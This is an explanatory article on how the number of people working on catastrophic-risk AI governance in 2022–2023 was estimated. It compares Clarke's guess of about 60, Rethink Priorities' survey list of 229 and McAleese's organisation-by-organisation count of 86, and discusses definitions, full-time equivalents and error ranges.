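# How many people worked on governing catastrophic AI risk in 2022–2023: the estimates and how they were made

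## Who counts as working on catastrophic-risk AI governance

Estimates from 2022 put the number of people working to govern catastrophic AI risks at roughly 60 to 150 worldwide. The estimators did nearly all their counting before or within weeks of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, so their figures don't reflect how its success changed the field. The field has grown considerably since then. Stephen McAleese, who made one of the 2022 estimates, put the number of full-time workers in governance and other non-technical work at about 500 in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025).

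AI governance is work on the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. This closely follows the definition Luke Muehlhauser gave in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, written for Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. His definition explicitly includes institutions other than governments, so it covers a company's own rule about when to release a model.

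Catastrophic-risk AI governance is the part of AI governance that aims to prevent extreme harm, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In 2022 many people doing this work called it "longtermist" AI governance, because concern for the very long-term future had brought them to it. The dangers they had in mind varied. *A summary of current work in AI governance*, which a research assistant wrote in mid-2023 after nine months in the field, lists an AI system seizing power, a slow loss of control as automation spreads, a dictatorship that AI makes permanent, war between great powers, and conflict between AI systems.

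### What the work consisted of

Strategy research is work on what people in AI governance should aim for. A typical question is how likely China is to become an AI superpower. Open Philanthropy funded this kind of research because people were unsure of basic things. Muehlhauser's example is tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, which might reduce catastrophic risk or might increase it by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards.

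Policy developers turn a goal into a measure that a government or company could adopt, such as norms on which research results an AI company should leave unpublished. Advocates then press for the measures they favour. For example, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, urged the UK government to take a more cautious approach to AI. Officials and company staff implement measures, as US officials did when they carried out the Biden administration's restrictions on exporting certain AI hardware to China. Field-builders bring in new people, as BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, did by running a part-time course on AI governance for newcomers.

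Research was the easiest of these to find a job in. Even in 2023, 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination* reported few openings in advocacy or in the auditing of AI companies, and few concrete proposals ready for a government to adopt. (80,000 Hours is a British nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and labour help most, and the main 2022 estimates appeared on that movement's online forum.)

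People in the field worked for several kinds of employer. Some were at university centres, such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, now closed, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The Centre for the Governance of AI researched the subject full time, while think tanks such as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington covered AI among other technologies. An older 80,000 Hours career review, *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, also pointed readers to the policy teams at OpenAI and DeepMind and to party politics. Open Philanthropy employed grantmakers. Governments employed some people too, though Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce, one of the best-known public bodies for this work, was only set up in 2023. Private philanthropy funded most of the field.

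### Two larger workforces with similar names

Technical AI safety researchers, who try to make AI systems themselves safe through machine-learning experiments or conceptual work, outnumbered the people working on governance. In August 2022, Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people worked directly on existential risk from AI (the risk of extinction or an equally permanent disaster), two-thirds of them on technical safety. In December he raised the total to 400 and the technical share to three-quarters. Both estimates leave about 100 people for governance, so using either total as the size of the governance field would overstate it by a factor of three or four.

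Some work could count as either technical research or governance. In early 2023 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested new models from OpenAI and Anthropic for dangerous capabilities before their release. The testing took technical skill, but 80,000 Hours lists it as governance because regulators might one day require such tests.

The other workforce, also called AI governance, is corporate. Its members make sure that the AI their employer builds or buys complies with the law and company policy. Many came from privacy work. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) opened an AI Governance Center for them in May 2023 (IAPP, 2023). By that December, it reported that 60% of organisations in its survey had a dedicated AI governance function or would probably set one up within a year. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues,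 2025) found that 77% of surveyed organisations were working on AI governance. Privacy teams had the main responsibility in 22% of cases, legal and compliance teams in another 22%, and IT in 17%.

This profession is far larger. The IAPP has predicted demand for "hundreds of thousands" of these professionals. It trains and certifies them, so it has an incentive to predict high demand, but even a tenth of that number would far exceed any of the 2022 estimates. Checking a bank's lending model for bias, for example, is useful compliance work but has almost no bearing on human extinction.

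### Four choices behind any count

Anyone estimating the size of this field has to decide who belongs to it, which jobs qualify, whether to count people or working time, and how to treat people who work on the subject one day a week.

People can be counted as working in the field by their motive, topic or employer. Counting by motive requires knowing why people do the work, which an insider who knows most of the field can judge but a stranger reading staff pages can't. A motive test would also exclude an official who worked on the chip restrictions purely out of concern about military rivalry, even though *A summary of current work in AI governance* called those restrictions the most influential decision yet in governing AI through its hardware.

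A count by topic includes that official. Muehlhauser chose grants this way. He would fund work likely to improve the outcome of "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's, whatever the grantee's own reasons. He also thought that relatively few people in AI governance shared Open Philanthropy's focus, so a count by topic should be higher than a count by motive. But the boundary of the topic is unclear. The EU's AI Act deals with systems already on the market and will also shape how companies handle much stronger ones, so reasonable people could disagree about whether a lawyer who works on the Act counts. Counting by employer avoids this question because it requires only a list of organisations and their staff, but it includes everyone on the payroll.

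A headcount includes a full-time researcher and a professor who writes one paper a year on AI treaties as one person each. Full-time equivalents (FTEs) measure labour instead. One FTE is the work of one full-time worker, so two half-time workers make one FTE. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international handbook for statistics on research and development, sets the standard definition for research staff. It divides the hours a person spends on research in a year by the hours conventionally worked in that year, with a maximum of one FTE per person. In an example from Statistics Poland's *Full-time equivalents (FTE)*, a half-time employee who spends half of that time on research counts as 0.25 FTE.

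The OECD recommends collecting both measures. Counting only people whose main job is research misses some of the effort, and counting everyone who does any research inflates the total. For very small contributions, it suggests a check at 0.1 FTE, or about 20 working days a year. Statistical offices can ask employers for this detail, but Hilton had no such data. He relied on AI Watch, a volunteer-built public database of people and organisations in AI safety, and on his own judgement about how much of each organisation's work was relevant.

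A count of researchers alone leaves out the advocates and officials described above, as well as the support staff who keep organisations running. The OECD includes an accountant who works for one research team but excludes the general accounts department. 80,000 Hours put support staff in a separate class, "complementary roles", and guessed that there were about 800 of them and 400 people doing the work directly. It was very unsure of the 800. On those figures, including support staff could triple the total.

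Trainees are another large group. One reader of Hilton's August post found 300 surprisingly low because they had met so many people in effective altruism with an AI focus. Hilton explained in the discussion that he was being strict. He left out people who were still building skills for a career in the field, and he didn't count the time he had spent writing 80,000 Hours' long article on AI risk. Official research statistics count trainees more broadly and include doctoral students whom a university pays to do research.

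The count depends heavily on the definition. Suppose a think tank has 40 staff. Ten of its researchers each spend 30% of their time on preventing disasters from advanced AI, and everyone else works on drones or trade policy or runs the office. Counting by employer gives 40 people. Counting by topic gives 10, or 3 full-time equivalents (FTE). If only four of the ten do the work because they fear extinction, counting by motive gives 4 people, or 1.2 FTE. Counting only people who work on the subject full time gives zero. Each count is correct under its own definition, and estimates for the whole field could range from 60 to 150 for the same reason, even with no disagreement about who works where.

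Some estimators gave a 90% confidence interval, meaning a range they thought had a 90% chance of containing the true number. These intervals are based on judgement, unlike the margin of error in an opinion poll, which comes from random sampling. Hilton's interval around his estimate of 300 people, which included technical researchers, ran from about 100 to about 1,500. When he revised the estimate, he explained that he was also uncertain whether he had drawn the boundaries of who counted in the right places, so better staff lists would remove only part of that uncertainty.

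### Why anyone counted

People counted mainly because of an argument about neglectedness, which means how few people or resources a problem already receives. The first people to work on a problem tend to take the best opportunities, so someone who joins a crowded field usually adds less than someone who joins an empty one. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* puts this into a formula, which it developed from an earlier version by Coefficient Giving:

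good done per extra person = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra person)

The three terms are scale, solvability and neglectedness, and the headcount is used to calculate the last. Adding one person increases a field of 100 people by 1% and a field of 10,000 by 0.01%. Percentages are the right unit if returns diminish logarithmically, as 80,000 Hours thinks they most likely do, because each 1% increase then produces about the same progress whatever the size of the field.

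Under the framework, a field's small headcount strengthens the case for joining or funding it only if others stay away for bad reasons. Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* offers one such reason, that companies have comparatively weak commercial incentives to invest in safety, which leaves a gap for philanthropy. But Muehlhauser called the reasons for staying away "understandable", because the issues were speculative and lay beyond most organisations' planning horizon, and progress might not be possible until later. If progress did have to wait, the low headcount partly reflected sound judgement about timing, and one more person would have added less than the formula suggests.

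According to the framework, a motivated person could also make a problem look more or less pressing by changing its definition. 80,000 Hours had some motive to count narrowly because it was urging people to work on AI risk. To address this, the framework scores only direct effort and accounts for work that helps by accident under solvability, where it lowers the estimated productivity of extra direct effort. This approach is consistent as long as the analyst uses one definition throughout.

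The framework's scoring table shows roughly how precise a count needs to be. A problem with 10 full-time staff scores 10 for neglectedness, one with 100 scores 8 and one with 1,000 scores 6, so each tenfold increase in staff lowers the score by two points. The 2022 estimates range from 60 people, which scores about 8.4, to 150, which scores about 7.6, a difference of less than one point. Confusing the field with a corporate profession of 100,000 people would lower the score to 2 and make the work look about a thousand times less neglected than a count of 100 does.

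## Two insider measures from 2022: a guess of 60 people and a survey list of 229

The lowest 2022 estimate came from Sam Clarke, who guessed that "around 60 people" worked in AI governance out of concern for AI's very long-term impacts. Clarke's introduction for newcomers, *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum on 17 January 2022, more than ten months before ChatGPT's release. In October and November 2022, the think tank Rethink Priorities sent a survey about the same field to 229 people it considered knowledgeable, almost four times Clarke's number.

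### Clarke's guess of 60

Clarke used Open Philanthropy's definition of AI governance and counted people by their motive, so the 60 would not include someone who drafted rules for advanced AI out of worry about jobs or civil liberties.

Clarke gave the guess in a single sentence, with no range, list of names or method, and didn't say whether it counted people who spent only one day a week on the subject. Clarke may have added up the people at each organisation, or may have chosen 60 by intuition. Clarke also commented under the post that there had been no time to estimate how much effort went into each kind of work, so nobody can split the 60 into researchers, advocates and officials.

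Clarke did list organisations, 15 in all. The research list included the Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), DeepMind, OpenAI, Open Philanthropy, Rethink Priorities, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Legal Priorities Project, plus some independent academics. The field-building list added four groups, among them existential-risk initiatives at Stanford and Cambridge. If all 60 people worked at these 15 organisations, the average would be four each. The real average must have been lower, because Clarke's overview also covers policy advocates and civil servants. Clarke expected to have forgotten some important groups, and a commenter soon pointed to strategy work at Convergence, which was not on the list.

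Counting everyone on these organisations' staff pages would give a number much larger than 60, because it would include many people without a longtermist motive. A commenter on Clarke's overview pointed out that very few people at CSET or The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, approached AI from anything like a longtermist angle. The share was higher at DeepMind and OpenAI, though still a minority. Only a few employers, such as the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy's AI team, consisted mostly or entirely of people with that motive. Clarke agreed, but the correction doesn't necessarily lower the 60, since Clarke had already restricted the number by motive and had written "some people at" before the research lists.

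A count by motive misses people who did relevant work, including people at CSET. Clarke classed CSET's mapping of the semiconductor supply chain as strategy research, and Muehlhauser listed it among the research he had found most informative since 2015. So people who mostly didn't share the longtermist motive produced some of the research that longtermists valued most, and the estimate of 60 includes almost none of them.

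Muehlhauser's writing supports a small number, though he never gave a headcount for the field. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), he described a shortage of people as one of three bottlenecks in his grantmaking. He wrote that very few people anywhere were sympathetic to longtermism, and even fewer had the interests, skills and experience for AI governance. As a result, the vast majority of Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking had supported people who, as far as he knew, weren't sympathetic to longtermism and may never have heard of it.

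Muehlhauser did estimate the pool from which longtermist recruits could come. In the 2019 Effective Altruism Survey, 40% of respondents ranked the long-term future as their top cause, and a separate estimate put the number of active effective altruists at about 6,500. Multiplying the two gives 2,600, and Muehlhauser estimated that "a few thousand" people would describe themselves as primarily longtermist. Clarke's 60 would be a little over 2% of 2,600. That seems believable for one specialty among several, but so would 40 or 120. A figure of 1,000 would be much harder to believe, since it would mean that more than a third of all longtermists worked in AI governance.

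Clarke's post drew 13 comments, at least one from a reader who seemed to know several of the organisations well, and nobody disputed the figure of 60. This is weak evidence, because people rarely argue with a number that an author calls a guess. I would not be surprised if it were off by a third in either direction.

 

### The 229 people on Rethink Priorities' list

Open Philanthropy commissioned the Rethink Priorities survey to help with another of Muehlhauser's bottlenecks, the lack of agreement about what to aim for. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing goals with other veterans of the field and found very little consensus, even on whether slower AI progress would reduce the risk. To collect such views systematically, Michael Aird and Max Räuker of Rethink Priorities asked people for their overall plan for surviving the arrival of transformative AI and how they would feel about funding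 going to each of 53 "intermediate goals". They also asked how likely people thought an existential catastrophe from AI was and when they expected transformative AI. They invited 229 people, and 107 (47%) replied.

*Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (2023) describes the 229 invitees as people Aird and Räuker "had reason to believe are knowledgeable" about longtermist AI governance. It gives no further criteria and doesn't break the 229 down by employer, motive or working hours. That matters less for an opinion survey than it would for a census, because a technical researcher who had thought hard about regulation could have useful views on the 53 goals without having held a governance job.

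The timing matters more. Rethink Priorities staff later called it unfortunate that they had run the survey before ChatGPT, because events since then had "majorly changed the landscape" of the work to be done, for example by opening policy windows (periods when governments are unusually willing to act). They thought later readers might notice odd omissions. Their comment was about the goals, but it applies to the invitation list too, since an official who took up the subject in spring 2023 would not have been on a list from the previous autumn.

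### A shorter list from a larger field

The Centre for the Governance of AI ran a similar survey after ChatGPT's release and documented much better how it chose whom to invite. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked experts whether they agreed with 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do, such as assessing a model's risks before release. They invited 92 people between 26 April and 8 May 2023, and 51 replied (55%).

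They chose the 92 by picking the relevant sectors, then organisations within each sector, then experts within each organisation, and finally adding some individuals from outside those organisations. They judged expertise by publications and roles, and also considered who was likely to be available and willing. Of the respondents, 25 worked at AI companies, 13 in academia and 13 in civil society (think tanks and other nonprofits).

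Schuett and colleagues believed that the 92 included a large number of the leading experts in a "relatively small field". They acknowledged that they had probably missed some and had likely favoured people they knew, and they said future surveys might include more junior people. David Reinstein and Lorenzo Pacchiardi (2025), in *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"*, reported that outside evaluators rated the paper highly but raised concerns about sampling bias. Leaving out junior staff would be a serious gap in a headcount, since they do much of the work in any young field.

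*New Survey* (2023), a blog post by Schuett and colleagues about the results, lists the 33 respondents who agreed to be identified. Eleven of them worked at Google DeepMind, including the technical safety researchers Rohin Shah and Victoria Krakovna. The list also includes Muehlhauser, the Harvard law professor Noah Feldman and the author Brian Christian. All of them could say something useful about how AI companies should behave, but a count of full-time governance workers would leave out several of them.

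The 2023 list is less than half as long as Rethink Priorities' list, although the field was growing by then. This is probably mostly because Schuett and colleagues wanted leading experts, while Aird and Räuker wanted anyone knowledgeable. Comparing the two lists therefore gives no information about growth.

### Why 60 and 229 can both be right

Different definitions explain the gap between Clarke's guess and the survey list more easily than growth does. For growth alone to explain it, the field would have had to almost quadruple between January and October 2022.

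Selecting people by knowledge takes in a wider group than selecting them by motive, because people can understand longtermist AI governance from funding it, studying a neighbouring subject, having worked in it or arguing against it. A survey invitation also doesn't show how many hours a person works on the subject.

Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose that, of the 229 people, 50 worked full time on AI governance for longtermist reasons, 40 worked on it full time for other reasons, 70 were technical safety researchers who followed policy, and 69 were grantmakers, academics and officials who spent part of their time on AI governance. If Rethink Priorities had missed ten other full-time longtermists, perhaps because they were new, Clarke's 60 would be exactly right. The full-time field would be at least 100 people, and the invitation list would still have 229 names.

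The ten overlooked people show that the number of workers could have exceeded 229. If Rethink Priorities judged its invitees correctly, 229 is closer to a lower limit on the number of knowledgeable people, because the organization is unlikely to have thought of everyone. The 107 replies come close to the figure of about 100 that other estimators reached, but only by coincidence, since the number of replies depended on who had time for a survey that autumn.

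Using 229 as the headcount would also modestly weaken the neglectedness argument. On 80,000 Hours' scale, a field with 60 full-time workers scores about 8.4 and one with 229 scores about 7.3.

### Estimating a hidden total from two lists

Two incomplete lists of a population can sometimes be used to estimate its size. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count fish. They catch, mark and release some fish, then make a second catch and count how many are marked. With lists of people, a name on both lists is equivalent to a marked fish in the second catch.

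If the second list is a fair sample of the population, the share of its names that also appear on the first list should be about the same as the share of the whole population on the first list:

overlap ÷ second list ≈ first list ÷ total

Rearranging gives the estimate:

total ≈ (first list × second list) ÷ overlap

For example, if two hypothetical lists of 80 and 50 people share 40 names, the estimated total is 80 × 50 ÷ 40, or 100 people. If they share only 20 names, the estimate is 200.

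The two real lists have 229 and 92 names, and multiplying those gives 21,068. The overlap is unknown, so the overlaps in this table are invented:

| Invented overlap | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| 80 people | 263 |
| 60 people | 351 |
| 40 people | 527 |
| 20 people | 1,053 |

The answer depends almost entirely on the missing number, and finding it would require matching names across two lists. Only 33 of the 92 names from the 2023 survey are public, and there is no published list of Rethink Priorities' 229 invitees. Someone with access to both lists could match them in an afternoon.

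Even then, the result would be hard to trust, because neither list was a random sample. Well-known people are likely to be on both, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Suppose a field has 200 people, of whom 50 are prominent and 150 obscure, and each of two surveyors independently finds 80% of the prominent people and 20% of the obscure ones. Each list then has 70 names, 40 prominent and 30 obscure. On average, 32 prominent and 6 obscure people will be on both lists, so the formula gives 70 × 70 ÷ 38, or about 129, which is more than a third below the true number.

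In this invented case, estimating each group separately corrects the total. The prominent group comes to 40 × 40 ÷ 32, or 50, and the obscure group to 30 × 30 ÷ 6, or 150, for the correct total of 200. But this works only if the analyst knows who is prominent and the surveyors chose independently within each group. The real surveyors moved in the same circles. Schuett and colleagues thanked Aird for suggestions, and Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grantmaking at the funder of the first survey, answered the second.

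Other problems would make the estimate too high instead. The 2023 survey targeted company staff and technical experts whom Rethink Priorities may have had less reason to invite, which would reduce the overlap between the two lists. The method also assumes that the population stayed the same from one list to the other, but ChatGPT was released between them, and people who entered the field in 2023 could not have been on the 2022 list. Even if all these errors cancelled out, the total would still count experts, many of whom worked mainly on something else.

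### The Effective Altruism Survey

Rethink Priorities also runs the much larger Effective Altruism Survey, which 3,567 people completed in 2022. *EA Survey 2022* (Sleegers and Moss) reports respondents' career strategies but doesn't divide them by cause. About 21% chose research, which would be roughly 735 people if everyone answered the question. Fewer than 10% chose government and policy, or at most about 356 people.

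Neither figure measures the size of the AI governance workforce. A governance researcher might have chosen "research" and a minister's adviser might have chosen "government and policy", but so might people working on malaria or animal welfare. The question was about strategy, and only a little over half of the respondents had full-time jobs, so a student who hoped to enter government could have chosen the same answer as a serving official.

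The survey did ask how respondents prioritized causes. Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization* reports that AI risk was among the highest-rated causes, and that 46% of respondents agreed that the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good. That is the motive in Clarke's definition, and it was obviously far more common than jobs in AI governance. Cross-tabulating the raw answers wouldn't solve the problem, because a count of people who chose government and policy and also gave AI risk top priority would include students and officials in unrelated departments and leave out everyone who had chosen research.

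The results can't be scaled up to a whole population either. In the discussion under *Announcing EA Survey 2022* (2022), David Moss explained that there is no way to draw a random sample of effective altruists and that nobody knows the community's true composition. The survey also missed AI governance workers who had no connection to effective altruism. Muehlhauser's grantmaking suggests there were many of them.

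Surveying the general public would avoid the dependence on one community, but it would require an impractically large sample. Moss described an American survey of about 6,000 people that found around 150 who plausibly knew what effective altruism was, and between one and three who seemed to have any real engagement with it. A field of 60 to 150 people worldwide is so much smaller than effective altruism that a sample of that size would almost certainly include none of them.

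## Stephen McAleese's count by organisation, 2022

McAleese (2022), in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, counted the people working on AI safety one organisation at a time. This method can count a field too small for a survey to find, provided the person counting knows where its members work. His total for the non-technical side was 86 people, which he rounded to 100. He published the count on the Effective Altruism Forum on 28 September 2022 and revised it heavily over the next four days as readers corrected him. The one later revision he recorded, in February 2023, added two technical research groups, so the non-technical count describes the field about two months before ChatGPT's release.

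### How he counted

McAleese defined AI safety as work done to reduce existential risk from advanced AI. The non-technical category covered research on AI governance and policy, plus "meta-level" research about the field itself, such as his own post. This category is close to catastrophic-risk AI governance, but McAleese was counting researchers. He used "researcher" loosely to include analysts and engineers as well as scientists, though his table leaves out government officials and most advocates.

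McAleese listed organisations, estimated how many people at each worked full time on the subject, and added up the estimates. He counted in full-time equivalents because he wanted to measure research capacity.

McAleese based his estimates on four kinds of evidence. He ranked staff pages as the most reliable, since they name the researchers, and answers from people who worked at the organisation second. Third was a count of distinct authors from publications and forum posts, which he collected automatically, and last were LinkedIn's employee numbers. All four show who works at an organisation better than they show how much of their time goes on existential risk. That hardly matters at the Centre for the Governance of AI, where nearly everyone works on the subject. At a university centre or a company with broader interests, he had to guess the relevant share.

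Each row of McAleese's table has a best estimate, low and high figures that he labelled a 95% confidence interval, and a confidence rating that reflects how much information he had.

| Organisation | Estimate | Range | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | 10 | 5–40 | Medium |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 10 | 5–15 | High |
| OpenAI | 10 | 1–20 | Low |
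| DeepMind | 10 | 1–20 | Low |
| Rethink Priorities | 8 | 5–10 | High |
| Open Philanthropy | 5 | 2–15 | Medium |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | 5 | 5–10 | High |
| Epoch AI | 4 | 2–10 | High |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 4 | 3–10 | Medium |
| Future of Life Institute | 4 | 3–6 | Medium |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 3 | 2–7 | Medium |
| AI Impacts | 3 | 2–10 | High |
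| Other | 10 | 5–30 | Low |
| Total | 86 | 41–203 | Medium |

McAleese's high-confidence rows add up to 30 people, his medium-confidence rows to 26 and his three low-confidence rows to 30, which is more than a third of the total. OpenAI and DeepMind make up two-thirds of the low-confidence count, and for each company the high estimate is 20 times the low one. A reader, Tristan Williams, later doubted that OpenAI had ten people working fully on long-term risks, because the company seemed more interested in nearer-term ones.

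McAleese warned that his non-technical figure was less reliable than his technical one, because technical research has clearer boundaries and he had put more work into counting it. When a reader pointed out that he was counting some technical researchers outside the listed organisations twice, he looked up every author who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical safety research, in the previous six months or so. For governance researchers outside the listed organisations, he only searched for a tag on Google Scholar.

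McAleese estimated 277 technical researchers, or about 300 after rounding, which brings his total to about 400 people. His conclusion also gives "around 100" as a conservative order of magnitude for all full-time AI safety researchers. That figure includes technical researchers and is separate from the 100 he got by rounding up the 86, so a citation of the post for "100 people" could refer to either.

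The 86 include seven people at Epoch AI and AI Impacts, whose work only loosely counts as governance. Epoch AI studies trends in AI, such as how fast the computing power used for training grows, and AI Impacts studies questions such as when advanced AI might arrive. Both fit under strategy research, but a stricter count would leave them out. The 86 exclude anyone at the Future of Humanity Institute who worked on governance, because McAleese put all ten of its people in his technical table. At the time, the institute's website listed one AI governance researcher, two people in its AI safety group, and nine scholars and affiliates.

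Eight of the organisations also appear on Clarke's list from January 2022, and McAleese's figures for them add up to 61, almost exactly Clarke's guess for the whole field. This is probably a coincidence, because Clarke counted people by motive, which would exclude most of the ten people McAleese counted at CSET, and also included policy advocates and civil servants.

### The "Other" row

The last row covers people at organisations McAleese didn't list. He found about 45 Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance" and counted about eight researchers among them at those organisations. He estimated 10 people for the row, with a range of 5 to 30.

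Scholars choose their own tags, so this search could count too many people or too few. A law professor who studies bias in hiring software or a specialist in corporate compliance might well choose "AI governance". A think-tank analyst who writes briefings for ministers may have no Google Scholar profile. One reader thought the right figure for the row was about four.

A different use of the same 45 profiles suggests a higher figure. Suppose the 37 other profiles all belonged to people in the named rows, which add up to 76. About 18% of the tagged scholars then worked outside the listed organisations. If 18% of the whole field did too, the capture–recapture formula gives the total:

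76 × 45 ÷ 37 ≈ 92 people

That would leave about 16 people for the "Other" row. McAleese didn't make this calculation, and it holds only if people with tagged profiles are typical of the field. But it does show a gap in his approach. He counted the eight outsiders with a tagged profile and added two, which allows for very few outsiders without one. His upper figure of 30 allows for more.

### What readers changed

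The first version of the table added up to 93. Within hours, a reader called Mauricio argued that about 55 was more accurate. Mauricio wrote that CSET wasn't focused on AI safety, that the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative had no full-time non-technical researchers, and that several other rows looked too high. Those corrections reduced the total to about 42, and Mauricio then added 13 people at Rethink Priorities and Open Philanthropy, which the first version had left out.

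McAleese replied, "Your estimate seems more accurate than mine." He then went back through the organisations one by one and ended up at 86. His recorded edits account for the whole change:

| Change | Effect on total |
|---|---|
| Stanford Existential Risks Initiative removed | −10 |
| GoodAI moved to the technical table | −10 |
| Epoch AI cut from 10 to 4 | −6 |
| Leverhulme Centre cut from 10 to 4 | −6 |
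| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative removed | −5 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk cut from 5 to 3 | −2 |
| Future of Life Institute cut from 5 to 4 | −1 |
| "Other" row added | +10 |
| Rethink Priorities added | +8 |
| Open Philanthropy added | +5 |
| OpenAI raised from 5 to 10 | +5 |
| DeepMind raised from 5 to 10 | +5 |
| Net change | −7 |

McAleese cut 40 people, or 43%, from the first version of the count and added 33. The final total is close to the original mainly because the overcounts and undercounts were about the same size, so the similarity isn't evidence that the first count was accurate.

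McAleese accepted most of Mauricio's objections. He removed both existential risk initiatives from the count, along with GoodAI, a company whose research plan, Mauricio noted, didn't mention public or corporate policy. The staff list at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk included many affiliates, advisers and co-founders. McAleese checked it, found three full-time researchers and four affiliates, and settled on a count of three.

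McAleese cut his estimate for the Leverhulme Centre twice. He found seven senior research fellows and 14 research fellows, many of whom also worked elsewhere, and first lowered the estimate to five. Mauricio pointed out that the centre's relevant page listed only five people. One of them was already in the count for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and another didn't seem to work on safety. Excluding both would leave three, but McAleese lowered his estimate to four.

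At the Future of Life Institute, Mauricio counted researchers, while McAleese counted people working on AI policy and governance. Mauricio found about two people with research titles and no research section on the website, since the institute did mostly policy work and field-building. McAleese found five people but entered four. Two is the better number for a count of researchers, but five is better for a count of everyone trying to govern catastrophic AI risks, because that count should include advocates.

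McAleese raised some numbers after comments from other readers. Peter Wildeford of Rethink Priorities reported that its AI governance and strategy team had eight members, and McAleese used that number. Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that OpenAI had more than five non-technical people, and McAleese then doubled its count to ten. He also doubled DeepMind's count, without giving a reason. For Epoch, he used four as a compromise between Mauricio, who had heard of about three full-time equivalents, and Stein-Perlman, who thought there were at least five. Stein-Perlman also said that AI Impacts had exactly five non-technical staff, but McAleese found two researchers and two support staff on its website and kept his estimate of three.

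Mauricio's remaining objections would lower the total further, from 86 to 71, if the "Other" row is counted as four people, the Leverhulme Centre as three, the Future of Life Institute as two and CSET as four (Mauricio said only "well under 10" for CSET). The unresolved disagreement was therefore about 15 people. Rounding 86 up to 100 added 14, and no one commented on this. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) rounded less, using a slightly recategorised version of the table, with a mean of 81, as one of three inputs.

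### How many people at CSET?

The largest unresolved disagreement was over CSET. After Mauricio's first comment, McAleese checked again and reported a core group of about five researchers with 20 to 30 others around them. He counted more than 20 publications so far that year, about half related to AI governance, and kept his estimate of ten. Mauricio replied that a reliable source put the number of safety-focused researchers well below ten. Neither named the researchers, so nobody else could check their claims.

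CSET's descriptions of its own work support Mauricio's view of the think tank's priorities. Its report on its first three years counted 53 full-time staff, and the longest write-ups were on immigration and AI talent, the AI workforce, semiconductor supply chains, cybersecurity and China. The achievements it highlighted for 2022 were similar, with immigration rules, the CHIPS and Science Act (a law subsidising American chip manufacturing) and export controls near the top. A year later, CSET (2023) divided its research into five lines. Only one, "Assessment", mentioned AI safety, and it also covered standards, testing, accidents and regulation.

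CSET worked on AI safety in 2022, but in a broad sense. A series of introductory CSET papers described AI safety as research into why machine-learning systems behave in unintended ways and how to make them reliable. That description covers both a system that fails to recognise a pedestrian and one that escapes human control. Some of the people who wrote about such failures surely had catastrophes in mind, but a publication list doesn't show which ones.

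McAleese's definition covers work done to reduce existential risk, and by that definition about four or five people seems better supported than ten. His check on the publications used a looser standard, because a paper can be about AI governance without being about existential risk. But if the aim is to count all work that matters for catastrophic risk, whatever its motive, ten could easily be too low, because CSET's semiconductor researchers would also count.

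The upper figure of 40 is much harder to defend on any definition. It would be three-quarters of the 53 full-time staff in CSET's three-year report, and CSET employed data scientists, translators and biotechnology researchers. It also greatly affects the range for the whole table.

### How wide the range should be

McAleese got his range of 41 to 203 by adding up all the low figures and then all the high ones. The true total could reach 203 only if he had underestimated nearly every organisation by about as much as his ranges allow. If the errors for different organisations were unrelated, this would almost never happen, because overestimates and underestimates would partly cancel. For example, he might have missed a few people at Epoch and counted a few too many at Open Philanthropy.

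The standard way to combine unrelated errors is to square the deviations, add them and take the square root. The calculation that follows is not McAleese's. It applies this rule to his 13 rows, in the order of the table above, separately for the distance from each estimate down to its low figure and up to its high one:

low end = 86 − √(5² + 5² + 9² + 9² + 3² + 3² + 0² + 2² + 1² + 1² + 1² + 1² + 5²) = 86 − √263 ≈ 70

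high end = 86 + √(30² + 5² + 10² + 10² + 2² + 10² + 5² + 6² + 6² + 2² + 4² + 7² + 20²) = 86 + √1,795 ≈ 128

If the errors were independent, the range would be about 70 to 128, a width of 58 people instead of 162. Squaring the errors gives the largest ones most of the weight. CSET's upper figure of 40 accounts for 900 of the 1,795 in the high end's sum of squares, and the "Other" row accounts for another 400. Lowering CSET's upper figure to 20 would reduce the high end from 128 to about 118. OpenAI and DeepMind account for 162 of the 263 in the low end's sum, so a reliable staff list from those two companies would do more to raise the lower limit than better data on the other 11 rows combined.

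The errors in these estimates can't be fully independent, because one definition applies to the whole table. Counting work on chip exports or the misuse of today's chatbots as reducing existential risk would raise the estimates for CSET, OpenAI, DeepMind and probably the Leverhulme Centre, while a stricter definition would lower them. CSET, OpenAI and DeepMind alone have a combined estimate of 30 and a combined range of 7 to 80. McAleese also made all the estimates, so if he tended to read staff pages generously, he would have done so for most organisations.

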